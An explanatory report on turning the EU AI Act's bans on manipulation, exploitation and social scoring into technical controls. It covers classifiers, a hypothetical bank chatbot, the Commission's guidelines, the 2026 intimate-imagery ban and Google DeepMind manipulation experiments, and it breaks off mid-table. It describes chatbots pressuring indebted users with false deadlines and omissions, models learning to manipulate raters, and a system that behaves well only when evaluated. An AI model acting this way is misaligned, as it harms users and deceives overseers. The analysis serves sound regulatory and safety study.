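# Turning bans on AI manipulation and social scoring into technical controls

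## What the bans say and what software can observe

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It places heavier duties on AI systems that pose greater risks, and Article 5 bans the practices that legislators considered unacceptable. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Point (b) bans the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Point (c) bans social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or traits and then treating them worse, either in an unrelated part of life or out of proportion to what they did.

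Companies that want to comply with such bans, and authorities that want to check on them, have reason to turn the bans into technical controls, meaning measures in software or data handling that prevent, detect or record a forbidden use. Some rules, such as one against storing card numbers unencrypted, translate almost word for word into a test that a program can run on a database. Points (a) to (c) are harder to translate because they depend on purpose, effect and harm, while the software mostly handles text, input data and logs.

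*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a book chapter on Article 5, describes the Act's approach as top-down because the legislators assessed the risk themselves instead of leaving that to whoever examines a case later. Whether a particular system falls under a ban is still a question of fact. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how the EU's executive reads Article 5, call for a case-by-case assessment and a narrow interpretation. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, wrote in its legal analysis series *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that it knew of no announced enforcement action under them. The guidelines are therefore the fullest account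 of what the terms mean in practice.

The bans apply to providers and deployers of AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the current text, sets out the Act's definitions of both. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. One company can be both. A deployer that uses a system in a forbidden way cannot use the provider's terms of use as a defence, even if those terms excluded that use.

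### Where the bans came from

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act contained a much narrower manipulation ban. It covered subliminal techniques, meaning stimuli outside conscious perception, used to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Critics found "subliminal" ambiguous and thought it missed the main danger. They argued that AI systems influence people through a growing ability to find out what a particular person is susceptible to, and that systems can use this knowledge without hidden images.

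On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban on subliminal ones. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) reproduces this wording and tries to make it more precise. The Future of Privacy Forum traces several other changes to the same negotiations. The final text also covers systems whose effect is to distort behaviour, even if nobody intended it. It includes financial harm and harm to groups as well as individuals, and it adds a person's social or economic situation to the list of protected vulnerabilities.

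Widening the ban changed the task of building a control. A program can check a video frame by frame for a flashed image, but a conversation that steers someone into a bad decision may contain no sentence that is objectionable on its own. The word "effect" meant that authorities no longer had to prove a company's intent, but they still had to prove an effect on the people exposed to the system.

The scoring ban also widened. The 2021 proposal applied to public authorities and those acting on their behalf, whereas Recital 31, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, refers to scoring by public and private actors.

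Much of the public debate about scoring had China in mind. China's social credit system, for which the State Council issued a plan in 2014, is a loose collection of records, blacklists and local schemes, and much of it concerns companies' compliance with regulations. It does not, as is commonly believed, give every citizen a single score that is computed from purchases, friendships and online posts and affects their opportunities throughout life. People on the best-known list of individuals have failed to obey a court judgment, typically by not paying a debt, and cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities, including Rongcheng, tried out points for residents, and private firms ran their own scores, such as Ant's Sesame Credit. Officials compile many of the lists by applying rules to files, with little use of AI.

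One of the European Commission's examples of a banned practice resembles the popular picture of social scoring, although it names no country. In the example, a government rates citizens on their social interactions, online activity, purchases and punctuality with bills, and those with low scores have trouble travelling, borrowing or finding work. China's list of judgment debtors is arguably a harder case. The travel ban has little to do with the debt, but a list that court staff compile by following rules may involve no AI system, and without one a similar list in Europe would fall outside the Act.

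### Manipulation and exploitation: points (a) and (b)

Point (a) covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if they do so "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of individuals or groups, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". People must also make a choice they "would not have otherwise taken", and this must cause, or be "reasonably likely" to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

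The ban covers a system only if it meets all of these conditions. The European Commission counts four: an AI system on the market, in service or in use; one of the listed techniques; material distortion of behaviour, as objective or effect; and significant harm. It also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition.

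The Act defines none of the techniques. The European Commission's guidelines describe a purposefully manipulative technique as one designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or a difficult moment in their lives. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. Under the guidelines, "purposefully" does not require human intent. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method rewards a model for answers people rate highly, so a model can earn rewards by manipulating the raters. Open persuasion with accurate information remains lawful, even when it appeals to emotion.

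The manipulation ban requires either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The objective may be the provider's, the deployer's or a goal implicit in how the system operates. The guidelines distinguish it from the "intended purpose" in the product's documentation. Companies are unlikely to state a manipulative aim there, so the documentation is of little help in establishing the objective. The distortion need not have happened yet, but an authority needs sufficient indication that it is likely, based on the circumstances, scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's influence on real behaviour.

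*Strengthening the EU AI Act* breaks an informed decision into four parts: the person comprehends the matter, has accurate information, is free from manipulation and understands the AI's influence. The European Commission's list is similar and spells out the available options and their risks and benefits. To decide whether a distortion of someone's judgement is "material", the Commission borrows the consumer-law test of whether a practice is capable of changing an average consumer's decision. That test is explicitly not statistical. No percentage of affected users triggers it, so engineers have no numerical limit to program against. A court exercises its own judgement, with behavioural research as an aid. Where a system tailors its messages so closely that the average person is no longer a useful yardstick, authorities may look at specific individuals.

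There is no numerical threshold for significant harm either. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the guidelines, whether it is significant depends on its severity, context, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Recital 29 adds that harms may accumulate over time, which matters for products that people use daily. It also allows for outside factors that a provider or deployer could not foresee or mitigate.

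Point (b) covers a system that "exploits any of the vulnerabilities" of people "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", whatever technique it uses. It still requires material distortion and significant harm, but it omits the phrase about informed decisions, on the basis that these vulnerabilities already reduce a person's capacity to decide. The European Commission accepts that a temporary condition such as over-indebtedness can count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness does not count, since anyone may experience it, but a system that exploits loneliness can still fall under point (a).

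The two bans are easy to confuse. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques among the conditions for both. A compliance team that built its checks from that list would look for lies and pressure and miss a system that sends accurate but ruinous offers to people it has identified as desperate.

### Social scoring: point (c)

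The scoring ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time". The basis can be how people behave socially or what they are like as individuals, and it makes no difference whether the system knows, infers or predicts those traits. It applies only if the score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that meets at least one of two conditions: the treatment occurs in social contexts "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected", or it is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

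According to the European Commission, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Because the ban refers to a period of time, it excludes one-off ratings from a single context, such as a grade for one exam. The score must cause the treatment, or be capable of causing it, but it need not be the only cause. The ban can still apply when a human official makes the final decision, if the AI output plays a sufficiently important role in it. It can also apply when one organisation computes the score and another acts on it.

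Unlike points (a) and (b), point (c) does not require significant harm or distorted behaviour. Unfavourable treatment means only that someone is treated worse than others, for instance by being selected for an extra inspection because of a score. Investigators can therefore avoid the hardest psychological questions and use a database to answer many of the others, such as which data went in, where they came from and what happened to people with low scores. The Future of Privacy Forum connects the test of unrelated contexts to purpose limitation, the data protection rule that data collected for one purpose may not be reused for an incompatible one. Organisations that follow this rule already keep some record of purposes. Deciding whether two contexts are "unrelated" or a penalty is "disproportionate" still requires judgement beyond what a database records.

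### Classifiers, judges and their errors

The controls that companies apply to conversations mostly work by sorting. A classifier is a model that assigns a message, conversation or account to a category, such as "breaks the policy" or "does not". An LLM judge is a large language model that follows written instructions, such as "does this reply put the user under false time pressure?", to label or grade another model's output.

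Both make mistakes, and two measures describe them. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the control flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. With FP for innocent cases flagged, TN for innocent cases correctly left alone and TP for violations caught:

- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

The two can differ widely when violations are rare, and both depend on someone having established which cases are violations. For spam, a person can usually do that by reading the message. For point (a), the true label depends on what happened to the user afterwards, so a classifier trained on conversations alone learns to recognise messages that look manipulative to whoever labelled them, rather than breaches of Article 5.

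In 2026 the EU adopted bans that suit such tools better. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). These bans apply to a kind of output. If a system was not built for such material, its provider's liability depends partly on whether reasonable technical safeguards were in place. The regulation's recitals list content classification, filtering, refusal training and abuse detection as examples. A classifier can check an image for nudity before the user receives it, but it cannot determine from the image whether the person depicted consented. The regulation left points (a) to (c) unchanged, as the Osborne Clarke edition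 shows.

### A budgeting chatbot and a costly loan

Suppose a bank offers its customers a budgeting chatbot. A software firm built it on another company's language model and sells it under its own name, which makes the firm the provider and the bank the deployer. A customer who is overdrawn and behind on two credit cards asks how to get through the month. The chatbot, which can read her account, recommends a consolidation loan. It tells her the offer ends tonight and that most people in her position have taken it. It doesn't mention the high interest rate or the free repayment plan she qualifies for. She takes the loan and defaults eight months later.

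The technique is the easiest element to observe. The urgency and the appeal to what others do are in the transcript, and an LLM judge could flag them within seconds. But to establish that the deadline is false, someone must compare the message with the actual terms of the offer, or find across many transcripts that the offer "ends tonight" every night. Omissions are even harder to detect, because a judge that has no information about the repayment plan cannot tell that it is missing.

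Evidence of an objective predates the conversation. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, may include an instruction to mention the loan whenever a balance falls below zero. The training reward, the signal that makes some answers more likely than others, may have counted completed loan applications as success. Either would be strong evidence. The bank may also have sales targets or staff bonuses tied to the product, but these will be in presentations and emails that software monitoring the chatbot does not cover. The company that supplies the underlying language model may have access to the prompts and replies passing through its service, but not to the bank's targets.

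Transcripts cannot establish the chatbot's effect, however many there are, because the legal question concerns what the customer would have done otherwise. Comparing customers who used the chatbot with those who did not is misleading, because people who open a budgeting tool probably have more money trouble than people who don't, and might have borrowed anyway. Random assignment removes that difference. Suppose the bank takes 10,000 indebted customers and randomly gives half of them the chatbot and the other half a plain page describing the same loan. If 450 of the 5,000 chatbot users and 200 of the 5,000 page readers borrow, the chatbot raised uptake from 4% to 9%, or by about 250 loans.

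That result shows influence but not yet material distortion, because a clear and honest explanation of a loan could also raise uptake. It would help to add a third group that uses the same chatbot without the deadline and the appeal to what others do. If about 430 of the 5,000 customers in that group still borrow, convenience explains most of the increase. If the number drops to 210, the pressure explains most of it. A short questionnaire on whether borrowers knew the interest rate would provide direct evidence on the "informed decision". The comparison can estimate how many borrowers would have declined without the chatbot, but none of this evidence identifies which ones. That may be enough for a ban that refers to "a person or a group of persons", but an individual seeking compensation would arguably need more. The law does not require an experiment, because a likely effect is enough. But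 without one, an authority has to argue from research on similar techniques, and the company can reply that its own customers are different.

The chatbot's log ends when the customer accepts the loan offer, before the harm occurs. Her missed payments, fees and damaged credit record build up over months in the files of the lender, credit bureaus and debt collectors, while nobody records her lost sleep. The lender may be a partner company rather than the bank. Assessing the loss also requires estimating what she would have paid in overdraft charges without the loan, and working out whether she defaulted because of its terms or because she lost her job in the meantime.

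Because the customer is over-indebted, point (b) may also apply. A tester can check this fairly simply by opening accounts that differ only in their balance, sending the same questions from each, and comparing the replies. If the loan and the pressure appear only for overdrawn accounts, the system is singling out people in debt.

| Legal element | Evidence that would show it | Who holds it | What a technical control can do |
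|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Transcripts; system prompt; true terms of the loan | Bank and software firm; lender for the terms | Flag pressure in the text; check claims against the terms |
| Exploited vulnerability, point (b) | Account data fed to the chatbot; different replies to indebted and other customers | Bank | Compare replies across test accounts |
| Objective | System prompt; training reward; sales targets; emails | Software firm for the reward; bank for the targets | Keep dated versions of prompts and rewards |
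| Effect and material distortion | Loan uptake with and without the chatbot, and with and without the pressure; what borrowers understood | Bank, if it ran the comparison | Assign customers at random and count |
| Significant harm | Arrears, fees, defaults, distress | Lender, credit bureaus, the customer | Little, unless someone links the lender's records to the chat |
| Causal link | Message, decision and loss joined in one record; other explanations ruled out | No single party | Establish the order of events by timestamp |

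Social scoring leaves different evidence. In an example from the European Commission, a municipality rates the trustworthiness of its residents, partly on overdue library books and rubbish left out on the wrong day, and withdraws benefits from those with low ratings. Dated entries in the municipality's tables show that the evaluation extends over time, and the list of input variables shows that it is based on behaviour. If the source of each variable was recorded, it shows that library data were used in a benefits decision. A program can automatically block such a transfer when the recorded purposes do not match. To establish that the score led to the treatment, an investigator can compare residents just above and just below the cut-off and count how often caseworkers depart from the rating. If one agency computes the score and another acts on it, each agency may hold only part of the data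 needed for that comparison. A court must decide whether losing a benefit is out of proportion to an overdue book, and software can at most supply the records of the behaviour and the penalty.

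## What the European Commission expects AI providers to build

The software firm in the budgeting example would have to choose its safeguards before any customer took out a loan. Article 5 does not list safeguards against manipulation, exploitation or social scoring. It prohibits companies from placing certain systems on the market, putting them into service or using them. The European Commission infers a duty to build safeguards from the first two prohibitions and sets it out in paragraphs 39 to 41 of its February 2025 guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, so ignoring them does not in itself break the law, but the Commission wrote them partly to help national authorities decide cases.

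### The controls named in the guidelines

The Commission expects each company to take the measures that its role and control over the system allow. Deployers should not use a system for a banned practice or bypass the provider's guardrails. Providers should not release a system, including a general-purpose one, that is reasonably likely to behave in a forbidden way or to be used directly for a forbidden practice. They should build in "effective and verifiable measures" against such behaviour and misuse, as far as the misuse is reasonably foreseeable and the measures are feasible and proportionate. They should also exclude banned uses in their contracts and tell deployers in the instructions what human oversight the system needs.

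The limit to foreseeable misuse applies only to providers. A deployer violates Article 5 by misusing a system in any way that amounts to a banned practice, even if no one could have foreseen it. Article 5 also applies to providers who release their systems under an open-source licence.

The Commission's example is a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative and deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm. Before release, its provider should take proportionate measures such as safe and ethical design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, transparency and user control, and information in the instructions. Elsewhere the guidelines mention testing before release, visible labels on chatbots and deepfakes, and adherence to industry standards. None of these comes with a specification. For the budgeting chatbot, they might look like this:

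| Control the Commission names | What the software firm could build | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and ethical design | A training reward that does not count loan applications | Dated copies of the reward |
| Technical safeguards | A filter that blocks any deadline missing from the loan's terms | How many false deadlines get through in test conversations |
| Restrictions on use | A contract term against pressure selling, and a block on such instructions in the system prompt | Whether the system accepts a forbidden instruction |
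| Transparency and user control | A notice that the bank earns money from the loan, and a switch that turns off product offers | The product itself |
| Information and human oversight | Instructions to refer customers in arrears to a debt adviser | The instructions, and a sample of referrals |
| Testing before release | Simulated conversations with indebted customers | Test results for each version |

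The filter and the simulated conversations produce numbers, but the guidelines set no pass mark, so it is unclear whether a filter that stops 80% of false deadlines is "effective". The Commission does accept compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion. This makes compliance teams' work easier, but a bank can give every disclosure the law requires and still have a chatbot that persuades customers to ignore them.

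A filter for manipulative wording will also block lawful uses. Some companies train staff to spot phishing by sending them fake emails that imitate attempts to steal passwords. These exercises deceive people on purpose, but the Commission puts them outside the ban because they are unlikely to cause significant harm. It takes the same view of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. A classifier that receives only the text of a phishing email cannot distinguish an exercise from a real attack, so the provider needs other evidence, such as a verified contract with the employer.

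Developers may study manipulation before release because the Act exempts research, testing and development at that stage, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory study with simulated customers is therefore exempt, but the randomised comparison described earlier could breach the ban because it would show false deadlines to a bank's actual customers. A lawful version might compare the existing chatbot with a more cautious one, or let volunteers make decisions with small stakes, though either would reveal less about how real debtors behave under pressure.

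### How far a provider may watch its customers

Contract terms have little effect unless someone notices when a customer breaks them. The Commission accepts that some bans depend so heavily on a specific purpose that the provider can do little beyond giving instructions and restricting use. Its example is a general-purpose system that can infer emotions. Employers may not use it to infer staff emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but the provider may be unable to tell where a customer has installed it. The provider should exclude the banned use in its terms and act once it learns of a breach, for instance from a complaint or from checks on a platform it operates.

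A footnote applies this more lenient treatment to points (d) to (h) of Article 5, which cover uses such as crime prediction, emotion recognition and facial recognition. It does not include manipulation, exploitation or social scoring, so providers whose systems could be used for these would presumably have to meet the fuller expectation of built-in safeguards. Yet a company that sells general scoring software may know as little about its customers' purposes as one that sells emotion recognition.

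Where appropriate, the provider may also monitor whether customers respect the restriction, depending on how it supplies the system and what information it has. The European Commission says such measures "should not amount to a general monitoring of the activities of the deployers", but does not explain where general monitoring begins. Reviewing one account after a complaint is clearly acceptable, while having staff read every customer's conversations to look for breaches probably is not. Automated scanning of all traffic is less clear. A filter that checks each reply and stores nothing is arguably a control on the provider's own product, but a searchable archive of what every customer does with it looks much more like surveillance of customers.

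The same guidelines call for ongoing monitoring of AI systems throughout their life to make sure they stay within the law. A provider can meet both demands by monitoring the system's behaviour and investigating a particular customer only when it has a reason. This is difficult for manipulation, because the false deadline may become visible only when someone compares many conversations from the same bank. Providers that let customers download a model have no traffic to monitor and depend on complaints, press reports and their own tests.

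### Manipulation that nobody intended

Because point (a) does not depend on human intent, it can also cover deception that a system learns in training. One of the Commission's examples is a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission says this may be prohibited if significant harm is reasonably likely. Such a system would pass the pre-release tests the Commission recommends, so a provider would also need evidence from ordinary use.

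The Commission does not count "merely incidental" behaviour as purposefully manipulative if the company has taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. It applies similar reasoning to hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce through a technical flaw. These may fall outside the ban if the provider has told users about the system's limits and built in safeguards to minimise errors, and if the system is neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections.

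The guidelines do not define "incidental". A workable test would be whether the behaviour helps the system do what its developers trained it to do. If the budgeting chatbot invents a deadline once in 10,000 conversations, with no pattern, that looks like an error. If invented deadlines become more common after each round of training that rewards loan applications, they have become part of how the chatbot sells loans, whether or not an engineer asked for them. The provider can check by giving successive versions the same questions and counting the invented deadlines.

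The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that breaches the ban unintentionally. Its provider wants to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and urges them to exercise excessively without resting or drinking water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect certain users to follow that advice and suffer, for example, a heart attack. The Commission considers it enough that the chatbot can distort some users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and that the provider has not taken appropriate measures against this.

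### The dispute over "purposefully"

Point (a) refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and critics have raised two objections to the word "purposefully". Some fear that it requires proof that somebody meant to manipulate, which would let many companies escape the ban. Others object that if no person needs to have had that purpose, the law must be attributing intent to software. The Commission answers that intent is sufficient but not necessary, since the ban also covers practices that only have the effect of distorting behaviour.

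The text only partly supports this. "With the objective, or the effect" refers to the distortion of behaviour, while "purposefully" describes the technique. A shop might deliberately put a countdown clock on its offers and unintentionally distort customers' decisions. The ban could then apply, and both phrases would keep their meaning. If an effect were enough to prove the technique as well, "purposefully" would be redundant. The guidelines don't require anyone to have intended the harm.

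But a reading that requires human intent does not fit the text well either. In point (a), the AI system "deploys" the technique, not the company behind it. The Act's definition of an AI system also refers to implicit objectives, and the Commission relies on this to count goals that nobody programmed. Neither provision requires software to have a mind. An implicit objective can be understood as whatever result the training made more likely, and engineers can document that.

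The scope of "purposefully" is also ambiguous, because grammatically it could apply to "manipulative" alone or to both "manipulative" and "deceptive". The Commission treats "purposefully manipulative" and "deceptive" techniques as separate types, so on its reading a deceptive technique does not have to be purposeful.

The most defensible reading is probably that the technique must be more than an accident, but that its purpose can lie in the system's design or training. The Commission's definition comes close to this with the phrase "objectively aim". The Commission's argument is weaker where it makes the exception for incidental behaviour depend on safeguards, because the lack of a filter does not make accidental behaviour purposeful. In practice, that condition makes the ban work like a duty of care. A company could object that the same guidelines call for a narrow interpretation, given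 the size of the fines, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Until then, dated records of what the developers rewarded, tested and corrected would help a provider under any of these readings.

### Fines, authorities and starting dates

A breach of Article 5 carries the Act's highest fine, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million. The legal commentator Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower of the two figures applies to small and medium-sized enterprises. A start-up with a turnover of €3 million therefore risks at most €210,000. EU institutions face fines of up to €1.5 million. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined and to what extent, which matters for social scoring by municipalities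 and welfare agencies.

National market surveillance authorities, which are part of the EU's product safety enforcement system, enforce most of these bans. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. In 2026 the EU expanded the role of the European Commission's AI Office. With some exceptions, the Office alone supervises AI systems when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. It would normally supervise a chatbot that a model developer offers under its own name. A national authority would still supervise the budgeting chatbot, because the software firm built it on another company's model.

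The Commission also supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, already requires these services to assess their risks, and the assessments could be useful evidence of manipulation. But the recitals of the 2026 regulation allow authorities to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

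Official sources give different dates for the start of enforcement. The 2025 guidelines give 2 August 2025 as the start date for the rules on governance, enforcement and penalties. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a review of the list of bans, gives 2 August 2026 for enforcement.

The difference comes from Article 113 of the Act, which brought the chapters on governance and penalties forward to 2 August 2025 but not the chapter on market surveillance. That chapter contains the investigative powers, the procedure for dangerous systems and the right to complain. It follows the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which the European Union restated in the 2026 regulation. The rules on fines therefore applied a year before the powers to investigate breaches. The correct start date for public enforcement is August 2026,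 a year later than the date in the guidelines. However, since 2 February 2025 anyone affected by a banned practice has been able to ask a national court for an injunction.

There is little public record of enforcement. In May 2026 member states were still designating their authorities. Neither that month's review nor the European Commission's press release of 2 December 2026, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, mentions a case that an authority has opened under Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum said earlier that it knew of no enforcement action, but this was before the investigative powers applied, so it is not evidence that companies were complying.

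### The May 2026 review

The Act requires the European Commission to reconsider the list of bans every year. For its first review, the Commission used 3,791 incidents dated from January 2024 to May 2025. They came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor uses AI to gather reports of harm from public sources, mainly news media. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. Another 10% or so involved products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission took a closer look at about 30% of the incidents, or roughly 1,100. About two thirds of these were possible breaches of Article 5 or similar enough to be candidates for a new ban.

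The Commission could not say whether Article 5 applied to some of these incidents because the monitor's short summaries did not contain enough information. The incidents it considered already covered included real-time biometric identification and emotion recognition at work. News reports usually mention what such systems do and where, but reports about manipulative chatbots rarely include the system prompt or training reward, let alone what the user would otherwise have done. The method probably also undercounts manipulation, because people who do not notice that a system has manipulated them will not report it to journalists.

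The Commission also ran a public consultation in the summer of 2025, which drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further bans. Several raised addictive design and dark patterns, meaning designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The Commission thinks points (a) and (b) already cover the most harmful cases, though no decided cases yet support that view, and that consumer law and the Digital Services Act may cover others. It is still monitoring these practices, along with companion chatbots and chatbots that offer mental support. Most member states saw no need to change the list of bans, but said they had little practical experience by which to judge it.

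The review found one gap. The Commission concluded that neither point (a) nor point (b) applied when someone uses AI to make a fake nude picture of a colleague, because this harms her without distorting her decisions. The EU closed that gap by law in July 2026.

### The ban on intimate imagery

The resulting ban on intimate material made without the person's explicit consent took effect on 2 December 2026, together with the ban on child sexual abuse material. The ban on intimate material covers realistic images, video and audio. The recitals list which body parts count as intimate and exclude cartoonish depictions. The ban covers edits to an existing intimate picture only if they expose more of the body or change the sexual activity, so adjusting the brightness is allowed.

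The text Jarovsky quotes sets different conditions for providers and deployers. A provider breaches the ban if the system is intended for such material. A provider also breaches it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. A deployer breaches it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, though a request to undress the woman in an uploaded photograph leaves little doubt about that purpose.

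The Act itself requires safeguards for this ban, whereas for points (a) to (c) the duty rests on the guidelines. The recitals are also more specific about what is adequate. The measures should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output, including when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways.

A tester can check that directly. Suppose a laboratory recruits 50 adult volunteers who consent to the use of their photographs, and sends an image generator 20 differently worded requests to undress each of them. If the generator returns a realistic nude in 30 of the 1,000 attempts without asking about consent, its safeguards failed 3% of the time. Another laboratory can repeat the test with the same photographs and requests. Unlike with the budgeting chatbot, the tester doesn't have to establish what a viewer believed, what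 the viewer would otherwise have decided or how much money was lost.

An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so the provider of a system intended to make intimate images should distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and proved. The provider of a general image generator can avoid the need to check consent by having it refuse all realistic nudes of identifiable people, though this also blocks some lawful pictures. A blanket refusal would not work for manipulation, because a chatbot that refused to influence any decision could not recommend the free repayment plan either.

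The ban is not easy to enforce, even though it is easy to check. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's women. Some of the 50 appeared only in leftover search entries, where the content may have been removed or may never have existed. The evidence is firmer for eight members, all women, who appeared in manipulated images that were still online, and for 22 members who had pages under their names with links to tools for making such images.

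Shultz and colleagues say most of the harm occurs on small sites, often hosted offshore. They want the ban to extend to these "gateway" pages and to the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can often remove its filters, and no provider monitors its use. The European Commission began with the companies through which people find the apps. On the day the ban took effect, it used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such tools away from users. It has also opened a complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises, and is taking comments on draft guidelines for the new ban until 8 January 2027.

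## Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation with 10,101 people

The European Commission expects providers to test chatbots before release, but its guidelines don't specify what a test for manipulation should measure. A provider could measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues such as appeals to guilt or false deadlines, or efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or actions after talking to the model. Counting cues is far cheaper because a program can do it on transcripts without recruiting anyone. A filter on a live chatbot also usually has little information besides the transcript. Such a filter can protect people from bad decisions only if the cues it counts are related to those decisions.

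Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, measured both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, a language model Google released in November 2025, with one experiment each on public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. They recruited 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India through crowd-working platforms.

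The design builds on *A mechanism-based approach to mitigating harms from persuasive generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion distinct from rational persuasion. It also separates process harm, the damage to someone's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, such as lost money or poor health. A failed attempt at manipulation causes only process harm. In the experiments, the number of cues is a proxy for process harm, and changes in belief and behaviour are a proxy for outcome harm.

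### How the experiments worked

In the policy experiments, participants learned about an issue in their own country, such as police use of live facial recognition in the UK or farm subsidies in India. In the finance and health experiments, the researchers used a cover story, telling participants that they were trying out an AI investment platform or an AI health platform. The finance group divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between two fictional funds, one stable and one risky. The health group chose between two fictional supplements, for instance a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves 30% of users groggy, and a slower one with few side effects.

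Everyone first recorded a view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering.** The participant chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The system prompt gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning the person over to the risky fund, and told it to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Non-explicit steering.** The model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
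- **Cards.** The participant read a set of static cards and did not talk to an AI.

The cards were also one-sided. In the policy experiments, all six argued for the same position, and the researchers presented them as summaries of opinions from Google Search. The experiments therefore compare a slanted chatbot with slanted reading material. No group talked to a chatbot without a hidden goal, so the results cannot separate the effect of the hidden goal from the effect of having a conversation.

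Afterwards, the participants gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if the participant had started out neutral or on the model's side and then moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80. If a participant had started on the opposite side, the researchers counted a flip when the answer crossed the midpoint.

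The experiments also tested behaviour in two ways. The first test asked participants for a commitment in principle, either by signing a petition in the policy experiments or by asking to speak to a financial or health adviser in the others. Asking for an adviser is an odd sign of manipulation, since a cautious person might do it too. The second test involved money. Participants could give part of a $3 or £3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 or £1 on their chosen mix of funds, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Amounts in India were in rupees. The campaign groups were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end, but participants believed the money was real when they made their choices.

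### What the odds ratios show

Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who experienced it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 people who talked to the model with manipulative instructions strengthened their belief and 328 did not, which gives odds of 316/328, or 0.96. Among the card readers, 99 did and 489 did not, so their odds were 99/489, or 0.20. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

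(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76

A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards. Beliefs strengthened for 49% of people in the chatbot group and 17% in the card group, so this change was about 2.9 times as likely with the chatbot, even though the ratio is 4.76.

The table gives the odds ratios for all three domains, with the countries combined. In each cell, the first number is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

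| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
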